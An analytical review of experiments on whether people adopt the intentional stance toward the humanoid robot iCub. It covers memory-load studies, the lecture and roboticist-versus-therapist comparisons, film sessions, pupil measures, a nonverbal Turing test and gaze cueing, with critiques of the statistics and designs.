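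| Experiment | When people held the grid in memory | Mentalistic answers faster by: simple grid | Mentalistic answers faster by: complex grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | While watching and choosing | 69 ms (not significant) | 207 ms |
| 3 | While choosing only | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 4 | While watching only | 43 ms (not significant) | 403 ms |

In the fourth experiment, people had finished with the grid before they saw the two descriptions, so memory load could affect their choice only through how they had interpreted the pictures. Spatola and colleagues conclude that mental effort matters early, when people form their idea of what iCub is doing, and much less when they later compare the descriptions.

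The contrast between the third and fourth experiments supports them, because the two estimates of the grid's effect are about 2.9 standard errors apart if the researchers coded the conditions the same way in both. A difference in significance alone would not be enough. A second analysis weakens the case somewhat. When Spatola and colleagues combined speed and the proportion of mentalistic choices into one score, the effect remained in the second experiment but was no longer significant in the fourth.

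People's choices changed much less than their speed. A complex grid made no detectable difference to how often they chose the mentalistic sentence in the second and third experiments, and raised the rate by about five percentage points in the fourth. If people first saw iCub as an agent and needed effort to correct this, loading their memory should have made them choose the mentalistic sentence more often. Spatola and colleagues say they were interested in speed, not the rate of choices, and hold that people can still override the default. Even so, the small change in choices counts against any strong version of the claim.

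The results across the experiments also fit poorly with the idea that mentalistic description is a simple default. Mentalistic answers had an advantage when there was no grid and when the grid was complex, but not when it was simple. If the advantage comes from a lack of spare effort, it should have been smallest with no grid. The first experiment used a different procedure, which may account for this. The grids also differed only modestly in difficulty. In a pretest with 20 people, average accuracy was 81 per cent for simple grids and 71 per cent for complex ones.

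The researchers also did not time anyone's first reaction. In the three grid experiments, the response keys stayed locked for three seconds after the descriptions appeared, to allow for differences in reading speed, and timing began only when the keys unlocked. By then people had also watched the story for five seconds. An impression that came and went in the first second would affect these times only indirectly.

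The early effect may instead reflect how general the sentences are. In the story about the girl and the ball, the mentalistic sentence gives the gist of the scene, while the mechanistic one depends on a detail, the movement of her hand. Someone busy remembering squares may catch the gist but miss the detail, and so find the mentalistic sentence easier to judge. Spatola and colleagues suggest something similar, that people encode goals more strongly than more specific information. An experiment could separate the two explanations by pairing a general mechanistic sentence with a detailed mentalistic one.

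Spatola and colleagues also concede that their results cannot decide whether people describe iCub mentalistically by default and then correct themselves, or whether mentalistic and mechanistic processes run in parallel and compete. A complex grid could produce the same response times by hampering the correction or by slowing only the mechanistic process. The experiments do support the narrower claim that people with little attention to spare while watching iCub are quicker to choose mentalistic descriptions of it.

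People may differ in their default stance. In the discussion of *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, Marchesi and colleagues allow that some people adopt the design stance toward humanoid robots from the start. People who build robots for a living are likely examples.

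## What people who know how robots work answer

An engineer who has programmed a robot knows why its hand stopped short of the cup, and has little need to suppose that the robot changed its mind. If people choose explanations in this way, InStance scores should fall as knowledge of robots grows. Wykowska's group tested this twice. Roboticists scored lower than psychotherapists, as predicted, but school students' scores rose after a lecture on robots.

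### Why knowledge should lower the score

The prediction rests on a theory of anthropomorphism from Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's *On seeing human* (2007). The theory gives three reasons why people see human traits in some things and not in others, and more readily at some times than at others. First, people know more about humans than about any other kind of agent, so they fall back on that knowledge when something unfamiliar seems humanlike (elicited agent knowledge). Second, they want to understand the agents around them and deal with them competently (effectance motivation). Third, they want company, so people who feel cut off from others anthropomorphize more (sociality motivation).

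*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* applies the theory to robots. A robot's shape, voice and gestures can bring knowledge of humans to mind. People are also more likely to anthropomorphize an agent when they feel anxious because they cannot predict what it will do.

Learning how a robot works should weaken both of these influences, because it gives people something other than human psychology to reason from and makes the robot less of a puzzle. Loneliness would presumably stay the same. But roboticists have more reason than most people to want to predict a robot, so their training should lower their InStance scores only if it also helps them make the prediction. Epley and colleagues were writing about anthropomorphism in general, and Wykowska's group extended the prediction to InStance scores.

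Earlier findings gave only weak support to the idea that people who know more about robots are less likely to adopt the intentional stance toward them. In the first InStance sample, people with some experience of robots scored only slightly lower than the others, perhaps by chance. Roselli and colleagues also cite a 2020 chapter by Ghiglino and Wykowska, who found that people with fewer years of education were more likely to adopt the stance toward robots, and suggested that these people had encountered less technology. But Marchesi and colleagues found no link with education among 106 people with 8 to 24 years of it. Years of education are also a poor measure of knowledge of robots, since a law degree, for example, takes several years but doesn't teach robotics.

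### A lecture that raised scores

In 2023, members of Wykowska's group reported a study in which they taught students aged 18 and 19 about robots. Fifty-six of the students attended an art school and 80 attended scientific or technical schools. The researchers excluded two others who had not named their school. The students first answered half of the InStance Test online, using a link that opened the day before the lecture. The 45-minute lecture then covered how robots work and what people use them for.

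At the end the researchers showed two videos of the same scene from one of their experiments, in which a person watches films with iCub. In the first video iCub seems to speak and move by itself. The second shows an experimenter in another room controlling it. The researchers wanted the students to see that iCub is a machine without a will of its own. Afterwards the students answered the other half of the test.

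| Students | Number | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 56 | 34.47 | 41.67 | +7.20 |
| Scientific and technical together | 78 | 34.97 | 41.79 | +6.82 |
| Those with technical training | 37 | 39.77 | 53.86 | +14.09 |
| Those from a purely scientific school | 41 | 30.6 | 30.9 | +0.3 |

The researchers published the first three rows. The last row follows from the two above it, because the 78 students consist of 37 with technical training and 41 without.

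Scores rose by about seven points overall, although the theory predicted a fall. The art students and the 78 others had nearly the same averages before and after. The researchers then dropped the 41 students from the purely scientific school and found that the remaining 37, the technical students, scored higher than the art students. In the abstract, they attribute this difference to "scientific/technical education" in general, which the full sample does not support.

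The 41 students whom the researchers dropped had hardly changed. So the rise among the scientific and technical students came from the 37 with technical training, who by the researchers' own reasoning should have been the hardest to persuade that iCub has intentions. All the students came from only four schools, and the researchers met them in two sessions, so the cause could as easily be a particular class, teacher or session as what technical schools teach.

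The change in score from before the lecture to after it also varied widely between students, with a standard deviation of about 25 points, calculated from the published statistics. If the changes followed a normal distribution, roughly four in ten students scored lower after the lecture than before it.

Two of the printed p values are wrong. A p value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Anyone can recalculate it from the F statistic, which compares the difference between averages with the remaining variation. For the overall rise, the researchers print F(1, 132) = 10.04 and p = 0.02, but the correct p is about 0.002. For the difference between technical and art students, they print F(1, 91) = 6.2 and p < 0.0001, but the correct p is about 0.015. Both corrected values are still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence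 for the overall rise is therefore stronger than the printed value suggests. The evidence for a difference between technical and art students is much weaker, especially because the researchers could have grouped the three kinds of school in several ways.

### Liking, a hidden operator or a different set of stories

The researchers suggest that the lecture worked through the mere-exposure effect, which the psychologist Robert Zajonc described in 1968. People tend to like a thing more after repeated exposure to it. Students who had become familiar with robots might have come to like them, count them as part of their own group, and so treat them as agents with intentions.

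One lecture is not much repetition, and the researchers did not measure whether the students liked robots any better afterward. People can also like a robot without taking the intentional stance toward it. The group's other work does not settle how familiarity affects people either. Roselli and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Ciardo and others in the group as evidence that people with more experience of robots tend to have more negative attitudes toward them and to see them less as social agents. The report on the lecture cites the same experiment as evidence that attitudes improve with repeated exposure. Both claims could be true if long experience and a few pleasant encounters have different effects.

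A simpler explanation is that students, who had just seen the operator at work in the videos, may have been ascribing mental states to that person instead of to iCub. "iCub was trying to cheat" would then be a loose way of describing what the operator was trying to do. The researchers tried to test this by comparing stories that show iCub with a person and stories that show it alone. They reasoned that students might take the person in the picture for the operator, which would raise scores mainly for the stories with a person, but they report that scores rose for both kinds.

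This check cannot rule out the explanation. The operator in the video sits in another room, so a student could imagine one behind every story, even those in which iCub is alone, and scores would then rise for both social and isolated stories. The statistics also don't establish the researchers' conclusion. They report the rise as F(2.313, 91) = 39.48, but the first number in parentheses is always 1 when a test compares two averages, such as before and after. Here it is 3, reduced to 2.313 by a standard correction, so the test must have compared four averages at once (social and isolated stories, each before and after). The large F could come mostly from the gap of about 20 points between social and isolated stories that Spatola and colleagues had already found. The researchers report no test of whether the rise differed between social and isolated stories.

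Children have reacted to a similar disclosure in the opposite way. In an experiment with 168 children aged 7 to 10, those who saw experimenters openly operate the small humanoid robot NAO considered it less autonomous and less humanlike than did children who met it with the operator hidden. Unlike the lecture study, this experiment had a comparison group that wasn't told about the operator. But it used different questions and younger participants, so it doesn't show that the students' scores should have fallen.

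The study had no comparison group that skipped the lecture, so the rise could have many causes. The students answered the second half of the test just after a visit from the people who had made it, and they may have been more interested, more polite or more used to the format. In another experiment, people attributed more intentionality to a virtual robot after interacting with it, whatever kind of behaviour it displayed, so scores can evidently rise without anyone explaining how robots work.

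The two halves of the test also contained different stories, and the researchers don't report matching the halves or giving some students the second half first. Based on the story averages from the 2019 sample, randomly splitting the 34 stories in half would produce a gap of seven points or more, in either direction, about one time in five. Splitting them in the order of the published table would have produced nearly equal averages of 40.8 and 40.6. Uneven halves would have moved every group in the same direction, so they could explain the overall rise but not the difference between the technical students and the purely scientific ones.

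### Psychotherapists and roboticists

Roselli and colleagues (the 2024 study of education) compared roboticists with psychotherapists, who had years of training rather than 45 minutes. The roboticists had a doctorate in robotics or were working toward one. The therapists had completed a psychotherapy school or were enrolled in one, which in Italy means three or four years of study after a master's degree. The two groups had therefore spent about the same time in education, but the therapists had learned to explain people by their mental states and knew little about robots. This time participants heard the two sentences of each story through earphones.

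Twelve roboticists and 14 therapists answered all 34 stories. The roboticists averaged 36.7 and the therapists 51.9, a difference of about 15 points (p = 0.02). The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 1.4 to 28.1 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from very small to very large.

Roselli and colleagues conclude that people with technical knowledge of robots attribute less intentionality to them. But the roboticists in their study know about robots, while the therapists they were compared with have practice inferring what other people think and feel, and either difference could explain the result. The 2019 sample offers a rough way to tell which matters more. Its overall average was 40.73, and its 17 members with some experience of robots averaged 36.69, almost the same as the roboticists. The published t value implies that the roboticists scored less than one standard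 error below the 2019 average and the therapists about two and a half above it. The comparison is loose because the 2019 participants read the sentences on a screen, but it suggests that the therapists were the unusual group and that the roboticists answered much like everyone else.

Even the therapists did not favour mental explanations overall. Their average is so close to 50 that they leaned neither way.

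### What else separated the two groups

All 14 therapists were women, and nine of the 12 roboticists were men. Among everyone recruited, the therapists averaged 34 years of age and the roboticists 28. Roselli and colleagues ran additional analyses of sex and age, but these cannot separate the effect of sex from that of profession because there were no male therapists. Neither age nor gender had made a detectable difference in the first InStance sample, which is somewhat reassuring.

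Differences in recruitment are harder to dismiss. The roboticists were all employees of IIT, the institute that develops iCub, and received extra holiday hours for taking part. The therapists came from the regional psychologists' association and received 50 euros. A roboticist at IIT may have seen iCub lose its calibration or drop a ball, and may choose the mechanistic sentence because it describes a real fault. The roboticists may also have known what their colleagues in Wykowska's group were studying, or have thought it unprofessional to say that a robot wants something. Roboticists from an institute without an iCub would have made a better comparison.

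Because their samples were small, Roselli and colleagues tried to check the result with a simulation. They generated 10,000 pairs of samples using the means and standard deviations they had observed, and tested each pair for a difference. The difference was significant in 6,580 pairs, which they report as a power of 0.66.

The simulation adds no independent support because it assumes that the true difference equals the observed one. Its result depends almost entirely on the original t value of 2.45. With 26 participants, a t value must exceed about 2.06 to be significant, and about two-thirds of simulated t values scattered around 2.45 will do so. Any study of this size with the same t value would produce the same figure, whether its finding was real or a fluke. If the true difference were half as large, about 7.6 points, only about one in five studies of this size would detect it. A difference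 had to reach about 13 points to be significant here, so a study that detected a smaller true difference would overestimate it.

### Brain activity at rest

Before the test, Roselli and colleagues recorded resting-state EEG while participants alternated between looking at a dot and closing their eyes. From the eyes-open recordings of 15 roboticists and 16 therapists, they measured the strength of beta rhythms (here 12 to 27 cycles per second) and gamma rhythms (here 28 to 45 cycles per second). In an earlier resting-state study by the group, beta rhythms had distinguished people with mentalistic leanings from those with mechanistic leanings. Other researchers had linked gamma rhythms to mentalizing.

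The researchers predicted that the therapists would show more beta and gamma power. The therapists did show more gamma power, at five electrodes over the right side of the back of the head (p = 0.03), but the groups did not differ in beta power, which was the half of the prediction based on the researchers' own earlier work. The gamma result is also less secure than it looks, because keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent when testing two ranges would normally require a p value below 0.025.

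Roselli and colleagues suggest that the extra gamma power reflects the therapists' training in mentalizing, and note that the electrodes lie near a brain region involved in mentalizing. But participants were resting during the recording and had not yet seen the stories about iCub. The difference in gamma power could come from any difference between the two groups, including age and sex. Even if training did cause it, that would not show that gamma power is linked to how people explain robots' behavior. Showing that link would require finding that, within each group, participants with more gamma power gave more mentalistic answers.

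### Why a lecture and a career may have different effects

The two studies are compatible because "knowing about robots" means something different in each. A student who has learned that engineers program iCub still can't tell why it glanced at an opponent's cards. Dennett's design stance is a way of predicting behavior, and the student can't use this fact to make a prediction. A roboticist who has seen iCub's neck motors malfunction can apply the design stance to the pictures. On this reading, practical knowledge of how a robot works might lower the score even though a general lecture does not.

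Therapists' training may also influence their answers. They spend their working days explaining behaviour by what people want, fear and believe, so mental explanations should come easily to them, and they may apply these to iCub even if they know as much about robots as the average person. Liking robots could also raise scores among students who enjoyed the lecture, and perhaps even among engineers, whose knowledge of robots would have the opposite effect. Neither study measured these influences separately, and one or more of them may have no effect.

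Researchers could separate them by randomly assigning people to learn how iCub's software produces its movements, to practise working out other people's thoughts, or to hear an unrelated talk. Everyone would rate how much they liked iCub, and half of each group would take the two halves of the test in reverse order.

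## Watching films with iCub and other changes to its behaviour

Wykowska's group has also varied what iCub does before people judge the same pictures that the roboticists and therapists saw. In one set of experiments, participants answered half of the InStance Test, watched short films with iCub and then answered the other half. In Genoa, scores rose by about 12 points when iCub greeted people and reacted to the films much as a person would, but barely changed when it beeped and talked about its calibration.

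Serena Marchesi and others in the group published these experiments in 2022 in *Belief in Sharing the Same Phenomenological Experience*. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* (Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of two of the three experiments in Singapore with another iCub and compares the scores from both countries.

### A film session with two versions of iCub

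The participant sat about 1.3 metres from iCub and watched three documentary clips about animals with it, each lasting about a minute and twenty seconds. In Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind*, the researchers explained that they chose watching films because friends and families often do it together, and chose animals because a human or robot character on the screen might have biased the answers.

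iCub behaved in a human-like way in Experiments 1 and 2, which differed only in which stories came before the films and which came after. In Experiment 3, iCub behaved like a machine.

| | Human-like iCub | Machine-like iCub |
|---|---|---|
| Before the films | Greeted the participant, introduced itself, asked the participant's name and suggested watching some videos together | Described the calibration it was going through |
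| Voice | An actor's recordings, edited to sound childlike | Text-to-speech |
| Eyes | Cameras located the participant's face so that iCub could make eye contact | Cameras switched off |
| During the films | Showed happiness, sadness or awe through its face, voice and movements | Repeated the same movements of torso, head and neck, with beeps in place of the emotional sounds |
| After the films | Said goodbye and invited the participant to fill in the questionnaires | No social exchange |

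A hidden experimenter played the greeting lines at suitable moments (Wizard-of-Oz control), so the part of the session that resembled a conversation depended on a person. The researchers had programmed each reaction to the films to occur at the climax of its clip, so iCub could gasp at the right time without following the film. The machine-like version had no hidden operator and ran through programmed actions.

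### How far the scores moved

The Singapore samples had 52 people with the human-like robot and 40 with the machine-like one. Based on the published statistics, the combined analysis appears to have covered 172 people, which leaves 80 for the two Italian experiments, or about 40 in each.

| Place and version | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genoa, human-like | 41.72 | 54.08 | +12.36 |
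| Genoa, machine-like | 43.41 | 44.97 | +1.56 |
| Singapore, human-like | 42.77 | 48.62 | +5.85 |
| Singapore, machine-like | 43.89 | 43.01 | −0.88 |

The machine-like groups make this design much stronger than the lecture study's, which had no comparison group. If the second half of the test contained stories that favour mental explanations, scores should have risen with both versions of the robot, provided both groups answered the same halves. Subtracting the machine-like group's change from the human-like group's removes that influence. The extra rise with the human-like robot was 12.36 − 1.56 = 10.8 points in Genoa and 5.85 − (−0.88) = 6.7 points in Singapore. Across both countries, the effect of the robot's behaviour on the change in scores was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

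Marchesi and colleagues found no significant effect of nationality and conclude that the result is robust enough to generalise across laboratories and continents. The Singapore data support this less firmly than the combined analysis suggests. The published F values imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 16 points, which puts the extra rise in Singapore about two standard errors above zero, right at the usual threshold for significance. The evidence is probably a little weaker than that, because scores after the films varied more in Singapore than in Genoa. The rise with the human-like robot was also half as large in Singapore as in Genoa. This difference could be chance, but 172 people are too few to show that the effect is equally strong in both countries.

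The two versions also ran as separate experiments with separate samples. In Singapore, the people who met the machine-like robot were about eight years older on average than the other group. The two groups had similar starting scores, which is reassuring, but random assignment would have been better.

Even the largest rise left people near the middle of the scale. The Genoa average of 54.08 is about one and a half standard errors above 50, so participants no longer leaned toward mechanistic explanations but didn't clearly favour mental ones. If everyone had used only the ends of the slider, the change would amount to choosing the mentalistic sentence for nine of 17 stories instead of seven. The InStance Test has no question about self-awareness, so these results don't support Live Science's report that the robot had tricked people into thinking it was self-aware.

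### What could have caused the rise

The two versions of the robot differed in almost everything a participant could see or hear, so several explanations fit the scores equally well. The title of the 2022 paper gives only one of them, the belief that iCub was sharing the participant's experience of the films.

The emotional reactions may have influenced participants' answers quite directly. In one InStance story, iCub picks a tool from a table, and participants choose between saying that it "grasped the closest object" and that it "was fascinated by tool use". Someone who has just heard iCub express awe at an animal film has a fresh reason to think it can be fascinated. They could reason this way without feeling that they had shared anything with the robot. The content of the reactions seems to matter as well as their timing, because the machine-like iCub also made sounds during the films,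 presumably at the same points, and its beeps had little effect.

Speech could raise scores in a different way. A robot that introduces itself and asks for a person's name seems to understand conversation, so it might well also understand that a girl wants a ball, as described in one of the mentalistic sentences. Participants who reasoned this way would be drawing a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence, since it was the hidden experimenter who understood them. Those who suspected an operator might have been thinking of the operator's mind when they answered. The machine-like robot's speech may have mattered too, because talking about calibrating itself gave a mechanistic account of its own behaviour. But its scores barely changed in either country, so this probably explains little of the gap between the versions.

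Only the human-like robot made eye contact, and it also spoke and showed emotion, so the separate effect of eye contact is unknown. In the Singapore experiment, the researchers excluded 20 of the 72 people who met this robot, because its joints failed or it could not recognise the faces of people wearing masks. Sessions in which only the face recognition failed would have shown roughly how people respond to a friendly, expressive iCub that doesn't make eye contact.

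The robot's speech, eye contact and emotional reactions might lead participants to believe they are sharing an experience with it, and that belief might in turn raise the score. The group's later chapter *Factors influencing the adoption of the intentional stance* sets out such a chain, in which interaction creates attunement, attunement makes the robot seem "like me", and people therefore see it as an intentional agent. The chapter applies this both to people who believe they share only an experience with the robot and to people who believe they also share a goal with it.

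The film experiments are compatible with this account but do not isolate the effect of the belief. To do that, researchers would have to keep iCub's behaviour the same and change only what participants believe about it. They could tell half of the participants that iCub is watching the film through its cameras, and tell the others, truthfully, that its reactions run on a timer. The belief would matter if scores rose only in the first group, whereas an equal rise in both groups would mean that hearing a robot laugh is enough to raise scores.

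Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. They answered 17 questions that contrasted mental and mechanical explanations, met a charming robot that chatted with them, and then answered 17 more questions of the same kind. Each person met only one version of iCub, which made the purpose harder to guess than if they had seen both, but still not difficult. The human-like robot also invited them to fill in the questionnaires, and some may have felt it impolite to describe it in mechanical terms. The researchers could check this by describing the session to people who had never met iCub and asking them to answer as they thought a participant would. If these people's answers showed a similar rise in scores, the rise in the real sessions would be less convincing evidence that participants had adopted the intentional stance.

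In 2025, Marchesi, Kompatsiari and colleagues studied how adopting the intentional stance affects people's attention when they interact with a humanoid robot (*Adopting the Intentional Stance Affects Social Attention*).

### Human-like movement without conversation

An earlier experiment by Marchesi and colleagues changed iCub's behaviour much less. In *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, their 2021 study of pupil size, participants watched iCub apparently playing solitaire on a laptop. From time to time, the robot turned its head toward videos playing on a second screen to its left. It did not greet anyone or react to the videos with laughter or awe.

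In the human-like condition, iCub reproduced the irregular head and eye movements of a person whom the group had recorded in an earlier experiment on distraction. In the machine-like condition, it repeated one fixed pattern of movement. Every participant watched both conditions, half of them starting with the human-like one, and responded to 17 InStance stories after each.

The average score was 43.44 after the human-like behaviour and 43.80 after the machine-like behaviour. The difference is tiny and in the opposite direction from the one expected, but with 34 people the result is less decisive than it looks. The published test treated the two sets of scores as independent, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly eight or nine points either way, wide enough to include a rise as large as the one in Singapore. Comparing each person's two scores directly would probably have given a narrower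 interval.

The researchers suspect that the first behaviour people saw influenced how they judged the second, and they recommend showing each person only one, as the film experiments did. Those experiments also added speech, eye contact and emotion, so it is hard to say which change made the difference. If the weak result with solitaire is accurate, natural variation in how a robot moves its head has little effect on InStance scores, and the rise after the films came from something more social. The group has also varied how repetitive iCub's gaze is, in *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting*.

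### What the pupils showed

Pupils widen when people work on a harder problem or become more aroused or alert. Marchesi and colleagues used pupil size mainly as a measure of mental effort, to test whether people think harder when a robot's behaviour conflicts with the way they usually explain robots.

Light changes pupil size far more than thought does, so the researchers kept the room dim and showed a scrambled version of each picture before the real one. The scrambled version had the same pieces, and therefore the same overall brightness, and served as the baseline. The researchers expressed pupil size as a proportional change from it. Participants heard the two sentences through headphones, to avoid the eye movements of reading, and the researchers measured pupil size while each sentence played.

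The main analysis compared nine people with low InStance scores, averaging 28, and 12 people with high scores, averaging 62. It left out the 13 in between. It used only which sentence each person had favoured, not the slider position. In this analysis, people in both groups chose mentalistic sentences more often after the human-like behaviour. The published coefficient means the odds of choosing one were about 1.7 times as high.

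This is hard to reconcile with the flat averages. Most people push the slider well to one side, so a shift of that size in their choices should have moved the average too, unless the 13 omitted people moved in the opposite direction. The discrepancy may come from the statistical model, which estimated the effects of the robot's behaviour and pupil size together, so its coefficient is not a simple comparison of how often people chose each kind of sentence. The claim that people were sensitive to the human-like movements needs a replication that also finds a difference in the plain scores.

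The pupils of the nine mechanistically inclined people widened more when they chose a sentence that matched the behaviour they had just seen, either a mentalistic sentence after the human-like behaviour or a mechanistic one after the machine-like behaviour (p = 0.005). The pupils of the 12 mentalistically inclined people tended to widen more when they chose a mentalistic sentence, whatever iCub had done, but this was not significant (p = 0.083). Marchesi and colleagues suggest that the mechanistic group noticed the details of the robot's behaviour and made an effort to take them into account, while the mentalistic group kept to its first impression.

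That interpretation fits only part of the original prediction. If effort comes from a conflict with one's usual view, mechanistically inclined people should work hardest when they choose a mentalistic sentence, and after the human-like behaviour their pupils did widen when they made such choices. But choosing a mechanistic sentence after watching a machine-like robot involves no conflict for them, and their pupils widened then too. The idea that they were working to integrate what they had seen fits both results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the data.

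The contrast between the groups is also uncertain, because the direct test of it was significant only when the researchers included the 13 people in the middle. The researchers also sorted people by their answers after both sessions with the robot, so the groups do not reflect a leaning that existed before the experiment.

Marchesi and colleagues also propose that mentalistically inclined people may have less "need for cognition", the enjoyment of demanding thought, but they did not measure it in this experiment. Spatola and colleagues measured it in the study that revised the InStance Test and found the opposite tendency, with people who enjoyed demanding thought giving slightly more mentalistic answers.

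### Expectations people bring with them

People's expectations may also explain why the same behaviour affects them differently. Marchesi and colleagues report that *More Than You Expect* (2019), by Jairo Pérez-Osorio and others in the group, found that people who expected more of robots tended to explain a robot's behaviour in terms of mental states. They suggest that high expectations may have led the mentalistic group in the pupil study to pay less attention to how mechanically iCub moved.

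The link could run in either direction. People who think robots can understand humans will readily accept that iCub understood what a girl wants, but people already inclined to explain machines in mental terms will also tend to expect more of them. Randomly varying people's expectations, for example by giving them different descriptions of what iCub can do, would help separate these possibilities.

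Expectations may also account for part of the rise after the films. The greeting made it seem that iCub could hold a conversation, so participants may have revised their idea of its abilities before the first clip began. On this explanation, the laughter and awe matter less than the impression of competence that the hidden experimenter created. Researchers could test this easily by asking people what they thought iCub could do before and after the greeting.

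### Is a person or a program pressing the button?

In other experiments, participants had to judge whether a human was controlling the robot's movements. Wykowska and colleagues describe early versions in which a robot pointed or looked toward something on a screen. In one condition, the movement always began after the same delay. In the other, a person set its timing by pressing a key, either live in another room or in a recording.

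Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022), in *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, used a joint task with iCub that they called a nonverbal Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a person's. Two people took part at once, each teamed with a robot, and responded to things that appeared on a screen. According to IIT, a participant's robot pressed its button either when the person in the other team pressed theirs or at times set by a program. The participant then judged whether a person or a program was controlling the robot.

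The researchers built the program by slightly varying an average human response profile. Its reaction times stayed within the human range but were distributed differently. Human reaction times typically cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slow responses.

Participants recognised the human above chance but did not reliably recognise the program. Wykowska told Inverse that iCub had passed the test because people could not tell whether a human or a program was producing its behaviour. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that observers may use the range of variation in a robot's timing as a hint of humanness.

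Participants can score above chance with the human but not with the program even if they cannot tell the two apart. If they answer "human" 60 per cent of the time in both conditions, they will be right about the human 60 per cent of the time and about the program 40 per cent of the time. If they instead answer "human" 60 per cent of the time for the human and 50 per cent for the program, they are exactly at chance with the program but have some ability to distinguish the two. Chance performance with the program therefore does not show that the two are indistinguishable. The test is whether people answer "human" at different rates in the two conditions.

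If participants did have some ability to detect the program, they must have used something other than the range of reaction times, since the program stayed within the human range. The obvious candidate is the shape of the distribution. The experiment would then show that a human-like range makes a program hard to detect, but that people still notice a little of how its timing otherwise differs from a human's.

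### Failing to detect a program is not ascribing beliefs

In the nonverbal Turing test, the researchers openly asked participants who was controlling iCub. Participants who answered "human" were attributing the button presses to a person in the other team. That person really has beliefs and intentions, but the participants need not have thought that iCub had any. Wizard-of-Oz control creates the same difficulty for the film experiments, although the researchers didn't ask about the controller openly there.

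Uncertainty about the controller is also compatible with the design stance. A participant who has no idea whether a human or a program controls the robot will guess "human" about half the time, and can do so without holding any view about what the robot believes or wants. Similarly, someone can be unsure whether a person or a timer switched on a neighbour's lamp without attributing desires to the lamp.

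People can also take the intentional stance toward something they know is a program. Dennett's chess player knows that the opponent is a computer but still predicts its moves by asking what it ought to do to win. This player would always identify the program correctly in a Turing test, despite using the intentional stance throughout the game.

The button-pressing task also gave participants little basis for ascribing beliefs. A rational agent's goals don't imply that it should respond in 420 milliseconds on one trial and 510 on the next. Irregular timing is a sign of a human nervous system, much as a slight tremor in a line suggests that someone drew it by hand.

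*A Non-Verbal Turing Test*, an earlier study with a virtual character, used the term "ascription of humanness" for this kind of judgement. Participants looked at objects on a screen, and the character followed their gaze between zero and six times out of six. They then judged whether a person or a computer controlled the character, which was always controlled by a computer. The researchers also told some participants that their partner was cooperative and others that it was competitive. This brings the two kinds of judgement closer together, because a participant who considers that a human opponent might look away on purpose is already reasoning about goals. People had much less to reason about when they judged the timing of iCub's button presses.

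The solitaire experiment fits this distinction. iCub moved its head and eyes exactly as a recorded person had, which is about as human as a robot's pattern of movement can be. Yet the average InStance score was the same as when iCub repeated a single movement over and over.

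## Whether people follow iCub's gaze

In the InStance Test and the nonverbal Turing test, people judge the robot. Wykowska's group has also measured how much iCub's gaze shifts people's attention. This shift takes a fraction of a second and requires no opinion about the robot. Wykowska expected people to follow the robot's gaze more readily if they treat it as an agent. The best evidence that beliefs about a robot affect gaze following comes from studies using photographs of faces on a screen, and the evidence from iCub itself is weaker.

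### The gaze-cueing task

In the version with the physical robot, iCub sits across a desk from the participant, with a screen on either side. Kompatsiari, Ciardo and colleagues (2018) ran each trial of the first experiment in *On the role of eye contact in gaze cueing* as follows.

1. iCub keeps its eyes closed for two seconds, then opens them for half a second.
2. It looks either at the participant's eyes or down at the table for 2.5 seconds.
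3. It turns its head and eyes toward the left or the right screen.
4. One second after the head starts to move, the letter V or T appears on one of the screens for a fifth of a second.
5. The participant, who has kept looking at iCub's face, presses one mouse button for V or the other for T as quickly as possible.

A trial is valid if the letter appears on the screen that iCub is looking at, and invalid if it appears on the other screen. In the basic task, half of the trials are valid, so iCub's gaze doesn't predict where the letter will appear. If the turn of iCub's head still draws participants' attention to one side, they should identify letters on that side faster. The gaze-cueing effect is the average response time on invalid trials minus the average on valid trials.

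These invented response times illustrate the calculation.

| iCub looks | Letter appears | Kind of trial | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Valid | 452 ms |
| Left | Right | Invalid | 470 ms |
| Right | Right | Valid | 471 ms |
| Right | Left | Invalid | 462 ms |
| Left | Left | Valid | 439 ms |
| Right | Left | Invalid | 487 ms |

The valid trials average (452 + 471 + 439) / 3 = 454 milliseconds and the invalid ones (470 + 462 + 487) / 3 = 473, so this participant's gaze-cueing effect is 19 milliseconds. Two of the invalid responses (462 and 470) were faster than the slowest valid one (471). Such overlap is common because a person's response times vary from trial to trial by far more than 19 milliseconds. If their standard deviation is 80 milliseconds, an effect calculated from 40 trials of each kind has a standard error of about 18 milliseconds. Researchers therefore need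 many trials and many participants to measure an effect of this size.

A gaze-cueing effect alone does not show that anyone ascribed a mind to the robot. *Can the robot "see" what I see?*, a 2023 study with the robot NAO, points out that arrows also shift attention, and people don't ascribe minds to arrows. Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (2012), in *I See What You Mean*, cite evidence that three-month-old infants already attend faster to an object when an adult's face looks toward it. They also cite evidence that when a target letter usually appears on the side opposite the cue, people can learn to direct their attention away from where an arrow points, but their attention still follows a gaze. Eyes therefore seem to have a stronger automatic effect on attention than arrows, but this effect could occur without any thought about what the owner of the eyes wants.

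Researchers learn more when they keep the face and its movements the same and change only what participants believe about it. If the cueing effect then changes, the change in belief must be the cause.

### The same face, described as a person or a machine

Wiese and colleagues did this in Munich with two photographs, one of a woman's face and one of EDDIE, a robot with a humanlike face. They edited the photographs so that the eyes seemed to move left or right. In the first experiment, the letter F or T appeared on one side half a second after the eyes moved. Each participant saw both faces over 480 trials.

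The researchers varied the instructions. In the first experiment, they told participants to expect a human and a robot. In the second, they told one group that a person was controlling the robot's eyes and the other that the woman was really a humanlike mannequin.

| What participants were told they would see | People analysed | Cueing by the woman's face | Cueing by the robot's face |
|---|---|---|---|
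| A human and a robot | 23 | 14 ms | 5 ms |
| A human, and a robot whose eyes a person controlled | 23 | 14 ms | 15 ms |
| A humanlike mannequin and a robot | 24 | 4 ms | 4 ms |

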